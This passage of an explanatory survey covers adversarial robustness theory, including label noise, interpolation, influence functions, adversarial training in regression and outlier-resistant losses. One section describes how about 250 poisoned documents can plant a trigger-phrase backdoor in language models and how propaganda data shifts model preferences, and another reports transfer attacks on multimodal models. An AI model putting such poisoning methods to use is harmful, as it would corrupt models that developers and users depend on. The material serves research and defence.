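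A better theorem would need further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal proved that when inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit about 1.01ᵈ noisy labels with almost no adversarial examples at small perturbation budgets. For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. The classifier confines each mistake to a tiny region around the mislabelled point, and few inputs fall near these points because they are so far apart.

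The regions that real networks misclassify are apparently not that small. Paleka and Sanyal give an example with data on a line in the plane. A classifier might be wrong at only one point on the line, but just above the line the wrong region might spread sideways, like the top of a T. A small upward shift would then cause a mistake at any point under the top. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer have some bias toward regions like this, and that the number of samples needed to make these networks vulnerable grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of hidden units.

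### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a simple task. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, images of the same digit were nearly identical, the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and its test and adversarial errors both stayed low. When the noise was strong, the network memorised all the wrong labels, and over a range of noise rates its test error stayed near zero while its adversarial error rose sharply.

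The timing and location of the adversarial examples also fit the explanation. Early in training, the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than at the end. In the network's last hidden layer, most successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training images of the same digit. On full MNIST, too, adversarial error rose much faster than ordinary error as Sanyal and colleagues randomised more labels.

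They also compared ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST with 15% of the labels randomised. The ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network did not fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels, so the labels it failed to fit were nearly all bad. But 15% of the training set is 9,000 images, so the network still fitted about 8,000 randomised labels, only about 900 of which would be right by chance.

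Random label errors probably harm robustness more than the mistakes people make. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to interpolate human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, uniformly random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

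Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours to endanger, while random errors also affect typical images. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random errors are nearly as damaging as errors placed by an adversary. With twice the perturbation budget and a logarithmic factor more data, random errors endanger at least half as many inputs as the adversary's errors do.

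The CIFAR-10 comparison is strong evidence that wrong labels aren't the main reason ordinary photograph classifiers are fragile. Networks trained on the clean labels are already easy to fool, and replacing 9% of those labels with human mistakes barely makes them easier to fool. Sanyal and colleagues also say that label noise is not the only cause. They made a CIFAR-100 classifier more robust without removing any wrong labels, by training it on the 100 detailed classes and then adding up its scores within each broader class.

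### Regressions that predict well and break easily

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly but still predicts new data well. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) proved that in linear regression, the same process that makes overfitting harmless on ordinary inputs can also make the model very vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations.

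Suppose a regression has a few strong features that carry the signal, and p weak features, each with variance v. Among the weights that fit the n training outcomes exactly, training picks the shortest list. If p is much larger than n, the weak features of different training points are almost at right angles to one another, so the regression can use them to absorb the noise in each outcome separately. With noise variance σ², this adds weights with a total squared length of about

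nσ² / (pv).

On a new input, the weak features are random relative to these weights, and the extra squared error is about nσ²/p. For n = 1,000, p = 100,000, v = 0.0001 and σ = 1, the extra error is only 0.01. But the extra weights have a squared length of 100, so the regression's input gradient has length 10. If the true weights have length 1, an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 can change the fitted prediction by about 1, while the correct prediction changes by at most 0.1.

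Hao and Zhang showed that under the conditions for benign overfitting, and with enough noise, the ordinary error goes to zero as n grows while the adversarial error goes to infinity for any fixed perturbation budget. Under further conditions, penalising large weights doesn't help, because either the adversarial error still grows without limit or the ratio of the ordinary error to the interpolating model's ordinary error does. They proved a similar result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights hardly change during training, so that the output is nearly linear in the weights.

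Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still have near-optimal adversarial error when the perturbations are moderate, so fitting noise does not always ruin robustness. Hao and Zhang attribute this exception to a low level of noise.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) derives the lowest adversarial error that any interpolating method can achieve in regression, which needn't be linear. It assumes noisy outcomes and n training inputs spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube. For a small budget r, interpolation adds an error proportional to nrᵈ, which is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. This is the same count as for the square, except that every outcome here contains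 noise, so every training point can do harm. Peng and Yang call the result a "curse of sample size".

In one simulation, they fitted 80 noisy points on a curve with a single input between −2 and 2. The median squared errors were:

| Method | No attack | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, which smooths the data | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same curve, altered at the training points to come within 0.3 of each outcome | 0.072 | 0.489 |
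| Local polynomial designed to interpolate | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest training point | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights that interpolate | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison. Their curves differ only at the training points. Ordinary test inputs almost never land on these points, but an attacker can find them. The network is the most fragile, though it also predicts badly without an attack.

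Peng and Yang conclude that interpolation may be a key reason why deep networks lack robustness, but their theorem doesn't establish this for photographs. The damage becomes severe when r reaches about n^(−1/d), which is 0.996 for 50,000 inputs spread evenly over a cube of 3,072 dimensions, almost the full brightness range. Like Paleka and Sanyal's law, the calculation applies to images only if they effectively have very few dimensions, or if networks spread their mistakes much more widely than necessary.

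### Interpolation without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found that interpolating even perfectly clean data can hurt robustness, so wrong labels are not the whole problem. They studied linear regression with more input variables than training points and outcomes that follow the true weights exactly. The attacker may move an input only at right angles to the true weights, so the correct answer never changes.

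Suppose there are n training points in d = 2n dimensions, so the data determine only part of the true weights. Let the true weights have length 1. The shortest interpolating weights then have a component of 0.5 along the true direction, where it should be 1, and a component of 0.5 at right angles to it, where it should be 0. The squared error is 0.25 in each component, and the ordinary error is their sum, 0.5. The attacker can exploit only the component at right angles, so the error in that component counts for more under attack.

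Shrinking all the fitted weights by a fifth means the model no longer interpolates. The error along the true direction rises to 0.36, and the error at right angles to it falls to 0.16. Ordinary error rises slightly, to 0.52. But for an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.4, Donhauser and colleagues' formula gives an adversarial error of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the interpolating model. A penalty on large weights has much the same effect.

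The same thing happened with adversarially trained linear classifiers on noiseless data. Stopping training early also improved robust accuracy in small neural networks trained to distinguish 1s from 3s, using MNIST images from which Donhauser and colleagues had removed doubtful examples.

Hao and Zhang describe the effect in Donhauser and colleagues' model as mild, and the example above supports that. Without noise, the interpolating weights are a projection of the true weights and can't be longer than them, so the adversarial error can't grow without bound. In Hao and Zhang's theorem, noise makes it do so. But interpolation can still be suboptimal with clean labels, and the implicit bias of training can produce a fragile network even on clean clustered data.

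### Tracing a prediction back to its training data

If bad training points cause adversarial examples, it would be useful to find those points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) proposed a way to do this by applying Hampel's influence function to networks.

Let θ be the trained weights, at which the average loss has slope zero, and let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. If we give one training example a little extra weight t, its loss gradient g pulls the weights away from θ until the curvature of the average loss balances the pull. The weights change by about

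−t H⁻¹g,

and the loss on a test input with gradient h changes by about −t h·H⁻¹g. Removing the example corresponds to t = −1/n, so we can estimate its effect without training the network again. For the mean, with loss ½(z − θ)², H is 1 and g is −(z − θ), which gives back the classical influence z − θ.

The formula assumes that the loss has a single best solution and that training has reached it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that modern networks usually violate both assumptions. Many different weights can fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse, and people usually stop training before it converges. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates are fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for ResNet-50, and very imprecise at the scale of ImageNet. *Revisiting the Fragility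 of Influence Functions* (2023) re-examined such experiments because the reason for the failures was unclear, and also examined how people validate the estimates.

A more basic problem arises when the network fits a training label exactly. With squared loss, g is then 0 at that point, so the formula gives the point no influence. This is correct for a slight increase in the point's weight, since the network already fits it. But removing a mislabelled point completely lets the network give the right answer nearby, and a derivative at t = 0 doesn't capture that effect. With the usual classification losses, g is small rather than zero, but the problem is similar.

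*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence estimates for networks match retraining poorly but closely match the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained network would change if we pushed it to fit one example better or worse while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values. *Steering by Influence* (2026) still justifies the method this way, and replaces H with an invertible approximation. Influence functions remain useful for finding training examples related to an answer, but they don't reliably predict what the network would have done without those examples.

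A small adversarial perturbation to the test input can change which training examples the estimates identify as responsible, because h in the formula depends on that input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that, in a simple network, this problem gets worse as the number of inputs to the network grows.

### Do networks have a breakdown point?

A breakdown point makes some sense for a network that predicts a quantity. Least-squares linear regression has a breakdown point of 1/n, as the mean does, and this approaches zero as the sample size n grows. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) proves that least-squares training of regression networks also has a breakdown point of zero in the limit of large samples. The definition has to use the network's predictions rather than its weights, because different weights can compute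 the same function. Training losses that resist outliers can raise the breakdown point considerably.

A high breakdown point can still be misleading. *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (2022) points out that if training limits the size of each gradient step and stops early, the weights can't go to infinity, whatever the data. Such a network never breaks down, even though it may be useless. The paper therefore excludes early stopping from its definition of the breakdown point.

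The classical definition is even less informative for classifiers, because their probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so no contamination can move them arbitrarily far. We could instead count the bad points needed to change the answer at one particular input. If the classifier interpolates its training data, a single mislabelled copy of that input is enough, however large the training set. So it can take far fewer bad points to make a network give dangerous answers in one small region than to make its whole fit meaningless.

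### Poisoning by number rather than by share

A backdoor is a deliberate version of such a local failure. An attacker adds training documents that teach a language model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger is a small but usually visible change to the input, and the model is vulnerable to it because of the bad training data.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the larger models trained on proportionally more data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of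 the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether number still matters more than share in larger models or for more complex behaviours, and the team didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

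For these attacks, the overall fraction of contamination is the wrong thing to measure. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words). A limit of one bad token in 100,000 would allow about 1,500 poisoned documents of the size used in the study, six times as many as the attack needed. A fixed percentage limit also allows more poisoned documents as datasets grow.

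The reason is probably the same as in the two-dimensional example. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so nearly all the documents that do are poisoned, and adding more clean text doesn't change that. A robust estimate of a mean can tolerate a small share of bad data because the good observations all carry information about the same mean, but clean text carries little information about what should follow a phrase it doesn't contain.

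The fraction of training data that is poisoned still matters for a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) trained language models with much larger shares of corrupted text and measured how well they predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. If the loss were smooth around a single best solution, the weights would move in proportion to the poisoned share, as the influence function predicts, and the damage would normally grow with the square of that share. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, another sign that the classical approximation doesn't describe these networks well.

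The share of poisoned text also mattered when the goal was to shift a model's preference between two named entities. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised a small model's preference for the favoured entity by 3.0 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% raised it by 18.6. Before fine-tuning, the effect at a given rate was about the same for larger models. Clean documents can also mention these entities and so compete with the poisoned ones, but they rarely contain an obscure trigger phrase.

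## What does training against worst-case perturbations achieve?

Ordinary photograph classifiers are easy to fool even when their training labels are clean, so better labels alone won't fix them. Adversarial training changes the fitting instead. It replaces each training input with the worst input within the perturbation budget and looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ max loss(yᵢ, φ(xᵢ + δᵢ; w)),

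where each maximum is over all changes with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε. For a deep network, finding that maximum is a hard problem in itself. For linear regression with squared error there is a simple formula, so we can work out exactly what the training does.

### The exact answer for linear regression

Let β be the list of coefficients and r = y − β·x the residual on one training example. A change δ to the input turns the residual into r − β·δ. With an l-infinity budget ε, the attacker can give β·δ any value between −ε‖β‖₁ and ε‖β‖₁, as in the earlier weighted sum. The worst choice pushes the residual further from zero, on whichever side it already lies, so

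max (y − β·(x + δ))² = (|r| + ε‖β‖₁)².

A linear model with coefficients β = (2, −1, 0.5) predicts 2 for the input x = (1, 1, 2). If the true value is y = 2.3, the residual is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.09. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 3.5, so an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can raise the squared error to (0.3 + 0.35)², or about 0.42. The coefficients (1, 0, 0.5) also predict 2, but their absolute values add up to only 1.5, so the worst squared error is about 0.20. Both sets of coefficients have the same least-squares loss on this example, but the second has a lower adversarial training loss.

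Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the formula for any norm. An l2 budget, for instance, replaces ‖β‖₁ with the ordinary length ‖β‖₂. Multiplying out the square and averaging over the training data gives

average r² + 2ε‖β‖₁ × (average |r|) + ε²‖β‖₁².

The first term is least squares, and the other two penalise large coefficients. Statisticians were already using such penalties. The lasso adds λ‖β‖₁ to the average squared error, which tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, and ridge regression adds λ‖β‖₂², which shrinks them all. The multiplier λ sets the penalty's strength.

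### Penalties as protection against uncertain data

The link between penalties and worst cases is older than adversarial examples. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) assumed that the true data lie within a known distance of the recorded values, and minimised the worst-case residual. The solution can be interpreted as Tikhonov regularisation, a ridge-type penalty, with the size of the uncertainty determining its strength.

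Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, did the same for the lasso. Their attacker may change each feature (one column of the data table) by a list of disturbances with l2 norm at most c, spread over the training examples in any way. The worst-case length of the list of residuals is then exactly

‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₁.

Suppose two examples have residuals 3 and 4, and the model has a single feature with coefficient 2. The vector of residuals has Euclidean length 5. With c = 1, the attacker does the most damage by shifting the feature by 0.6 and 0.8, in proportion to the residuals and with whichever sign makes them larger. The residuals become 4.2 and 5.6, and their vector has length 7, which is 5 + 1 × 2. No attack can do more, because the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths.

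Minimising this expression gives the same solutions as the lasso, after a change in penalty strength. This offers one explanation for why the lasso sets some coefficients to zero. Roughly, a feature keeps a non-zero coefficient only if it remains relevant under every allowed disturbance. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, describes sparsity as a consequence of robustness for this reason.

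Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) point out in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that adversarial training limits the change to each example (a row of the table), whereas Xu and colleagues limit the change to each column. The column version is called the square-root lasso.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place both methods in one family, using the Wasserstein distances from the comparison with outliers. The attacker gives example i a budget tᵢ, with a limit on the p-th power mean of the budgets. At p = ∞ every example gets the same budget, which is adversarial training. At p = 2 the attacker can perturb well-fitted examples less and badly fitted ones more, which gives the square-root lasso if the input budgets are measured in the l-infinity norm. With residuals of 1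 and 3, ‖β‖₁ = 1 and a limit of 0.5, the worst average squared error is 7.25 at p = ∞ and 7.49 at p = 2. Below p = 2 the worst average is infinite, because squared error grows faster than the p-th power of the distance moved, so the attacker can raise the average without bound by moving a tiny share of the data far enough.

### How close is the match?

In adversarial training, the average absolute residual multiplies part of the penalty, so the penalty isn't simply the lasso's. That average is constant, though, if all outcomes are positive, the inputs average to zero and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its outcome. Every residual is then positive or zero, and their average equals the average outcome for any such β. With an l-infinity budget, the penalty then depends only on ‖β‖₁, and Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training solves a lasso problem.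 With an l2 budget, it solves a ridge problem. The match is approximate under the weaker condition that the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. On a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients and ten measurements, the coefficients from l-infinity adversarial training and the lasso are almost indistinguishable over a range of penalties.

Small budgets behave quite differently when there are more coefficients than examples. Take one example with y = 1 and an input of length 1, an l2 budget, and coefficients β = ax. The worst-case error, before squaring, is

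|1 − a| + ε|a|.

For any ε below 1, this is smallest at a = 1, which fits the example exactly, and for any ε above 1 it is smallest at a = 0. Ridge regression would instead give a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ rises. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a general version of the adversarial result for data that allow an exact fit to any outcomes. Up to a threshold budget, adversarial training returns the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly, and beyond a second, larger threshold it returns zero.

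So training against small perturbations doesn't stop a regression from fitting noise. In the earlier benign overfitting example, which had 1,000 training points and 100,000 weak features, the first threshold is roughly 0.03. Training with a smaller l2 budget would return the same fragile coefficients as training without perturbations.

Even at larger budgets, adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso, because its penalty adjusts automatically to noise in the outcomes. Noisier data have larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty. The best λ for the lasso depends on the noise level, which people rarely know. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for l-infinity training in which the choice of budget doesn't depend on the noise level. On a dataset for predicting a trait of wheat from its genes, adversarial training with a budget from a formula of this kind did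 about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

### Why this gives no protection against outliers

Adversarial training takes its worst-case formula from robust optimization, which looks for the decision that does best under the worst disturbance in a specified set. *The Trimmed Lasso* (Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder, 2017) contrasts this pessimistic strategy with least trimmed squares, a classical robust regression method that can discard a fixed number of the worst-fitting observations before fitting the rest.

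The earlier sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 shows the difference. If the values are outcomes of a regression with one coefficient and an input that is always 1, least squares gives their mean, 102. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 minimises the sum of (|yᵢ − β| + 0.1|β|)² and gives 81.6. Least trimmed squares gives 2.5 if it can discard one value. Adversarial training moves the estimate a little towards the good values, but only because it shrinks every coefficient towards zero.

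Training against worst-case perturbations doesn't stop a mistyped outcome from distorting the fit, because the loss doesn't limit any observation's influence. An observation with residual r pulls on the coefficients β in proportion to |r| + ε‖β‖₁, which has no upper limit. Adding an attacker increases the error at every point, including the mistyped one, and never lets the fit discount a point. The attacker may also change each input by up to ε = 0.1 but can't change the outcomes, so the correct data isn't among the versions that training considers.

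Bertsimas and colleagues applied the two strategies to the same set of disturbances, in which at most k features are wrong, and derived a different penalty from each. The pessimistic strategy penalises the k largest coefficients, because an attacker would choose those features. The optimistic strategy, with a further penalty in the formula, leads to the trimmed lasso, which penalises all the coefficients except the k largest. If the coefficients are 5, 3 and 1 and k = 1, the first penalty is proportional to 5 and the second to 3 + 1.

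### The price in ordinary accuracy

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out the cost exactly for independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1. Let β₀ be the true coefficients and σ² the noise variance. The ordinary error on new data is

E = σ² + ‖β − β₀‖₂²,

and under an attack with an l2 budget ε it becomes

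E + 2√(2/π) ε‖β‖₂√E + ε²‖β‖₂².

This is the earlier formula again, since the average absolute value of a normal residual is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. Javanmard and colleagues showed that with unlimited data, the best compromises between the two errors are all scaled-down copies of β₀. With σ = 1, ‖β₀‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Share of the true coefficients kept | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
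|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shrinking the coefficients by a fifth adds only 4% to the ordinary error and removes about 10% of the error under attack. Most of the further increase in ordinary error brings little reduction in the error under attack, and shrinking beyond the third row makes both errors worse.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, extended the analysis to other norms and to correlated inputs. They proved that penalising the true coefficients with strength ε² comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error under attack. In the example, this rule shrinks each coefficient to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its true value, and the resulting error under attack, 1.85, is 5% above the minimum. They call this solution's ordinary error the "free lunch" threshold, because accepting that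 much ordinary error is enough to achieve the best possible robustness, up to the constant factor.

Part of this trade-off comes from how these papers define an error. The attacker changes the input, but the original outcome still counts as correct. If the true relationship is linear, changing the input also changes the expected outcome, so this definition penalizes a regression with the true coefficients for predicting that change. An imperceptible change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, so the trade-off may not carry over to image classifiers.

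Javanmard and colleagues found that when there are fewer examples than coefficients, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowers the ordinary error, because it reduces the damage from noise. With ten examples per coefficient, it barely lowers the ordinary error, which soon rises as the budget grows.

### A derivative with respect to the budget

Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, adapted Hampel's influence function to measure the same cost. Instead of adding a little data at one point, they move every training input by a tiny amount in its worst direction and ask how the fitted weights react:

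I = dθ_ε/dε at ε = 0, which equals −H⁻¹Φ.

Here θ_ε is the weights after adversarial training with budget ε, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the ordinary loss, and Φ is the average rate at which those worst-direction moves change the gradient with respect to the weights. The formula has the same form as Koh and Liang's formula for a single training example, with Φ in place of that example's gradient.

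The ordinary loss is flat at its minimum, so a small shift in the weights barely raises it. The cost is about

½ ε² I·HI,

and doubling a small budget quadruples it. For the regression in the table, this comes to 0.64ε², or 0.0064 for a budget of 0.1. At ε = 0.5 it predicts an increase of 0.16, whereas the fit that is best under attack actually adds 0.23, so the approximation is already poor at that budget.

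Deng and colleagues found that a more complex model can lose either more or less accuracy on unperturbed inputs when it is trained for robustness. Suppose 100 independent features each affect the outcome by a random amount, and the regression uses only some of them. If the noise has the same variance as each feature, the error added by robust training is in the ratio of about 9 to 26 to 1 for 10, 50 and 100 features. Omitted features act as noise and increase the added error, so using all the features reduces it. But Deng and colleagues also let the perturbation budget grow with the average length of the input, which accounts for much of the initial rise.

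The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, or at least that training has reached a single, well-separated minimum. Ordinary influence functions rely on much the same assumptions, which makes them unreliable for large networks. In a test on MNIST with a kernel method that mimics very wide two-layer networks, the approximation improved as the perturbation budget shrank.

### When the robust answer is the complicated one

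*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a regression problem in which perturbations never change the correct answer. The inputs are mostly whole numbers, and the correct output for any input near a whole number is that number. The true function is therefore a staircase, flat around each whole number, and is both accurate and robust.

With 40 training examples, ordinary training fits something close to a straight line, which is nearly right at the whole numbers, where most test inputs lie. Adversarial training has to keep the function flat around each training point, so it fits a staircase with steps at those points and does badly at whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, the training set includes all the whole numbers, and adversarial training has lower error on unperturbed inputs than ordinary training.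 The loss is convex, so poor optimisation can't explain why adversarial training does worse with 40 examples.

If the true function is flat everywhere, the simplest function is also the robust one, and adversarial training helps at every sample size tested. Whether adversarial training helps or hurts therefore depends on whether robustness requires a simpler or a more complicated function. In Javanmard and colleagues' regression it requires smaller coefficients, so adversarial training helps most when data are scarce, whereas on the staircase that is when it hurts most.

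Both patterns appear in networks. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the ordinary test error, and the improvement was larger when there were fewer training examples. On CIFAR-10 it raised the ordinary test error, but by less as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate that the increase would disappear with enough data. In the staircase problem, they mostly eliminated it by using an ordinary model to label 1,000 extra inputs and then training robustly on those too.

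### Adversarial training of deep networks

Madry and colleagues brought the min-max formula into general use for deep networks in 2017. They couldn't compute the worst perturbation, so they searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes the search as starting at a random point within the budget and typically running for about 20 steps. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the search finds.

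The method produced the first large gains that survived stronger attacks, but, as Schmidt and colleagues found, much of the robustness didn't carry over to new images. Raghunathan and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 are similar to theirs:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, no attack | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Test accuracy, under attack | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Training accuracy, under attack | not given | 100% |

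Part of that gap comes from robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images rises during adversarial training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Stopping training at the peak matched the gains from nearly all earlier refinements to adversarial training.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how much this kind of training improves with more data and larger networks. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, their best network reached 74% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks that had shown many earlier defences to be weaker than they seemed. Their fitted scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting much closer to that level through scale alone would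 take an impractical amount of computation.

They also showed a small group of people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of these images no longer matched their labels, so they weren't true adversarial examples. This can happen despite the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, because a blurry picture of 32 × 32 pixels can stop looking like a frog without coming close to any other photograph in the collection. The gap between 90% and 100% is therefore partly a fault of the test, but the gap between 74% and 90% is a real shortfall of the networks.

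Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack may exist. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because it counts only the images for which a proof rules out every successful attack within the budget. In linear regression the two limits are equal, since the formula gives the worst case exactly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Durgule found that adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves during the attack, so the curves could not replace measuring robust accuracy.

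Training on vast numbers of images and texts didn't remove this vulnerability by itself. In 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues reported success rates above 90% in making GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 misdescribe images. They computed the perturbations on other, openly available models, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. OpenAI has since replaced the three models, so the result is only indirect evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

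### How far the linear theory carries over

A network is nearly linear close to a given image, so adversarial training should penalize the l1 norm of its input gradient, as it penalizes ‖β‖₁ in regression. Qin and colleagues' experiments with nearly linear networks are consistent with this. The regression theory also correctly predicts that robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy and that the size of the reduction depends on the amount of data. But on CIFAR-10, the reduction changes with more data in the direction the staircase example predicts, which is the opposite of what the regression theory predicts.

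The formula for the worst-case error no longer holds when the model is nonlinear. Deng and colleagues note that even for quadratic models, robust optimization is NP-hard when the set of allowed changes has flat faces, as it does under an l-infinity budget. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) recovers a formula for kernel methods, which apply a linear model to a fixed nonlinear transformation of the input. If the attacker changes the transformed features instead of the input, the worst squared error is again (|r| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ measures the size and roughness of the fitted function. This is at least as large as the error from any input change that moves the features by no more than ε, so the training still guards against those changes. The result doesn't cover deep networks, which learn their transformation during training.

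A second difference probably matters more for the gap between 100% and 45.8%. A linear regression has the same input gradient everywhere, so training that makes it less sensitive at the training points makes it equally less sensitive at every other input. Only its residuals can be worse on new data. A deep network can be insensitive to small changes around each of 50,000 training photographs and still be very sensitive to them around a new one.

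## Do outlier-resistant estimators make networks harder to fool?

Unlike adversarial training, outlier-resistant methods limit how much one bad value can change the fit. Whether they also protect against adversarial examples depends on whether the attacker changes some of the training data, a few parts of a single input, or every part of an input slightly.

### Losses that limit each example's pull

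Huber's loss stops a training example's pull on the weights from growing once its residual r passes a threshold. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, go further and let the pull of distant examples fall almost to zero. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, their method, rRNet, chooses the weights that maximise the sum over the training examples of

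exp(−βr² / 2σ²).

The pull of one example is then proportional to r × exp(−βr²/2σ²). The tuning parameter β runs from 0, which gives least squares, to 1:

| Residual, in units of σ | Pull, least squares | Pull, Huber with threshold 1.345 | Pull, rRNet with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.345 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.345 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.345 | 0.000003 |

rRNet estimates σ with the same loss as the weights, because σ determines which residuals count as large and outliers inflate its usual estimate. It alternates between updating the weights and updating σ.

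Ghosh and Jana proved that, for any β above 0, a single training outcome has only a limited influence on the network's predictions, however wrong that outcome is. They also proved that any such β raises the breakdown point from zero, as in least squares, to 50%. The second proof is about the weights that minimise the loss exactly, but their training algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a point where the loss is flat.

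In simulations, they fitted a network with five hidden layers to 800 noisy points on a wavy curve and shifted some of the outcomes by about 20 times the noise. The table gives average squared errors on clean test data, of which 0.01 is unavoidable noise:

| Loss | No bad outcomes | 10% bad | 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.0126 | 0.0702 | 0.4102 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0149 | 0.0667 |
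| Tukey, an older loss whose pull also falls to zero | 0.0132 | 0.0130 | 0.0181 |
| rRNet, β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0132 | 0.3148 |
| rRNet, β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0133 | 0.0140 |

The best value of β depends on how much of the data is bad, which people rarely know. In another simulation, the bad examples had extreme inputs as well as wrong outcomes. When 30% of the examples were bad, Huber's loss did hardly better than least squares (errors of 0.224 and 0.230), while rRNet with β = 0.3 had an error of 0.008. This fits the theory, since Huber's loss doesn't limit the influence of extreme inputs.

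The improvement on real data was smaller. For predicting the strength of concrete, rRNet lowered the error from 14.0 to 10.9, compared with 11.6 for the best older method. These figures leave out the largest fifth of the test errors, and rRNet's figure is the best result from five values of β, so they probably make rRNet look slightly better than it is.

As with linear regression, a fit that resists outliers can still be very sensitive to its input. The wavy curve in the first simulation is

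√(x(1 − x)) × sin(2.2π / (x + 0.15)),

and moving x from 0.05 to 0.06 raises its value from 0 to 0.24, on a curve that never leaves the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Even a perfect fit has to do the same.
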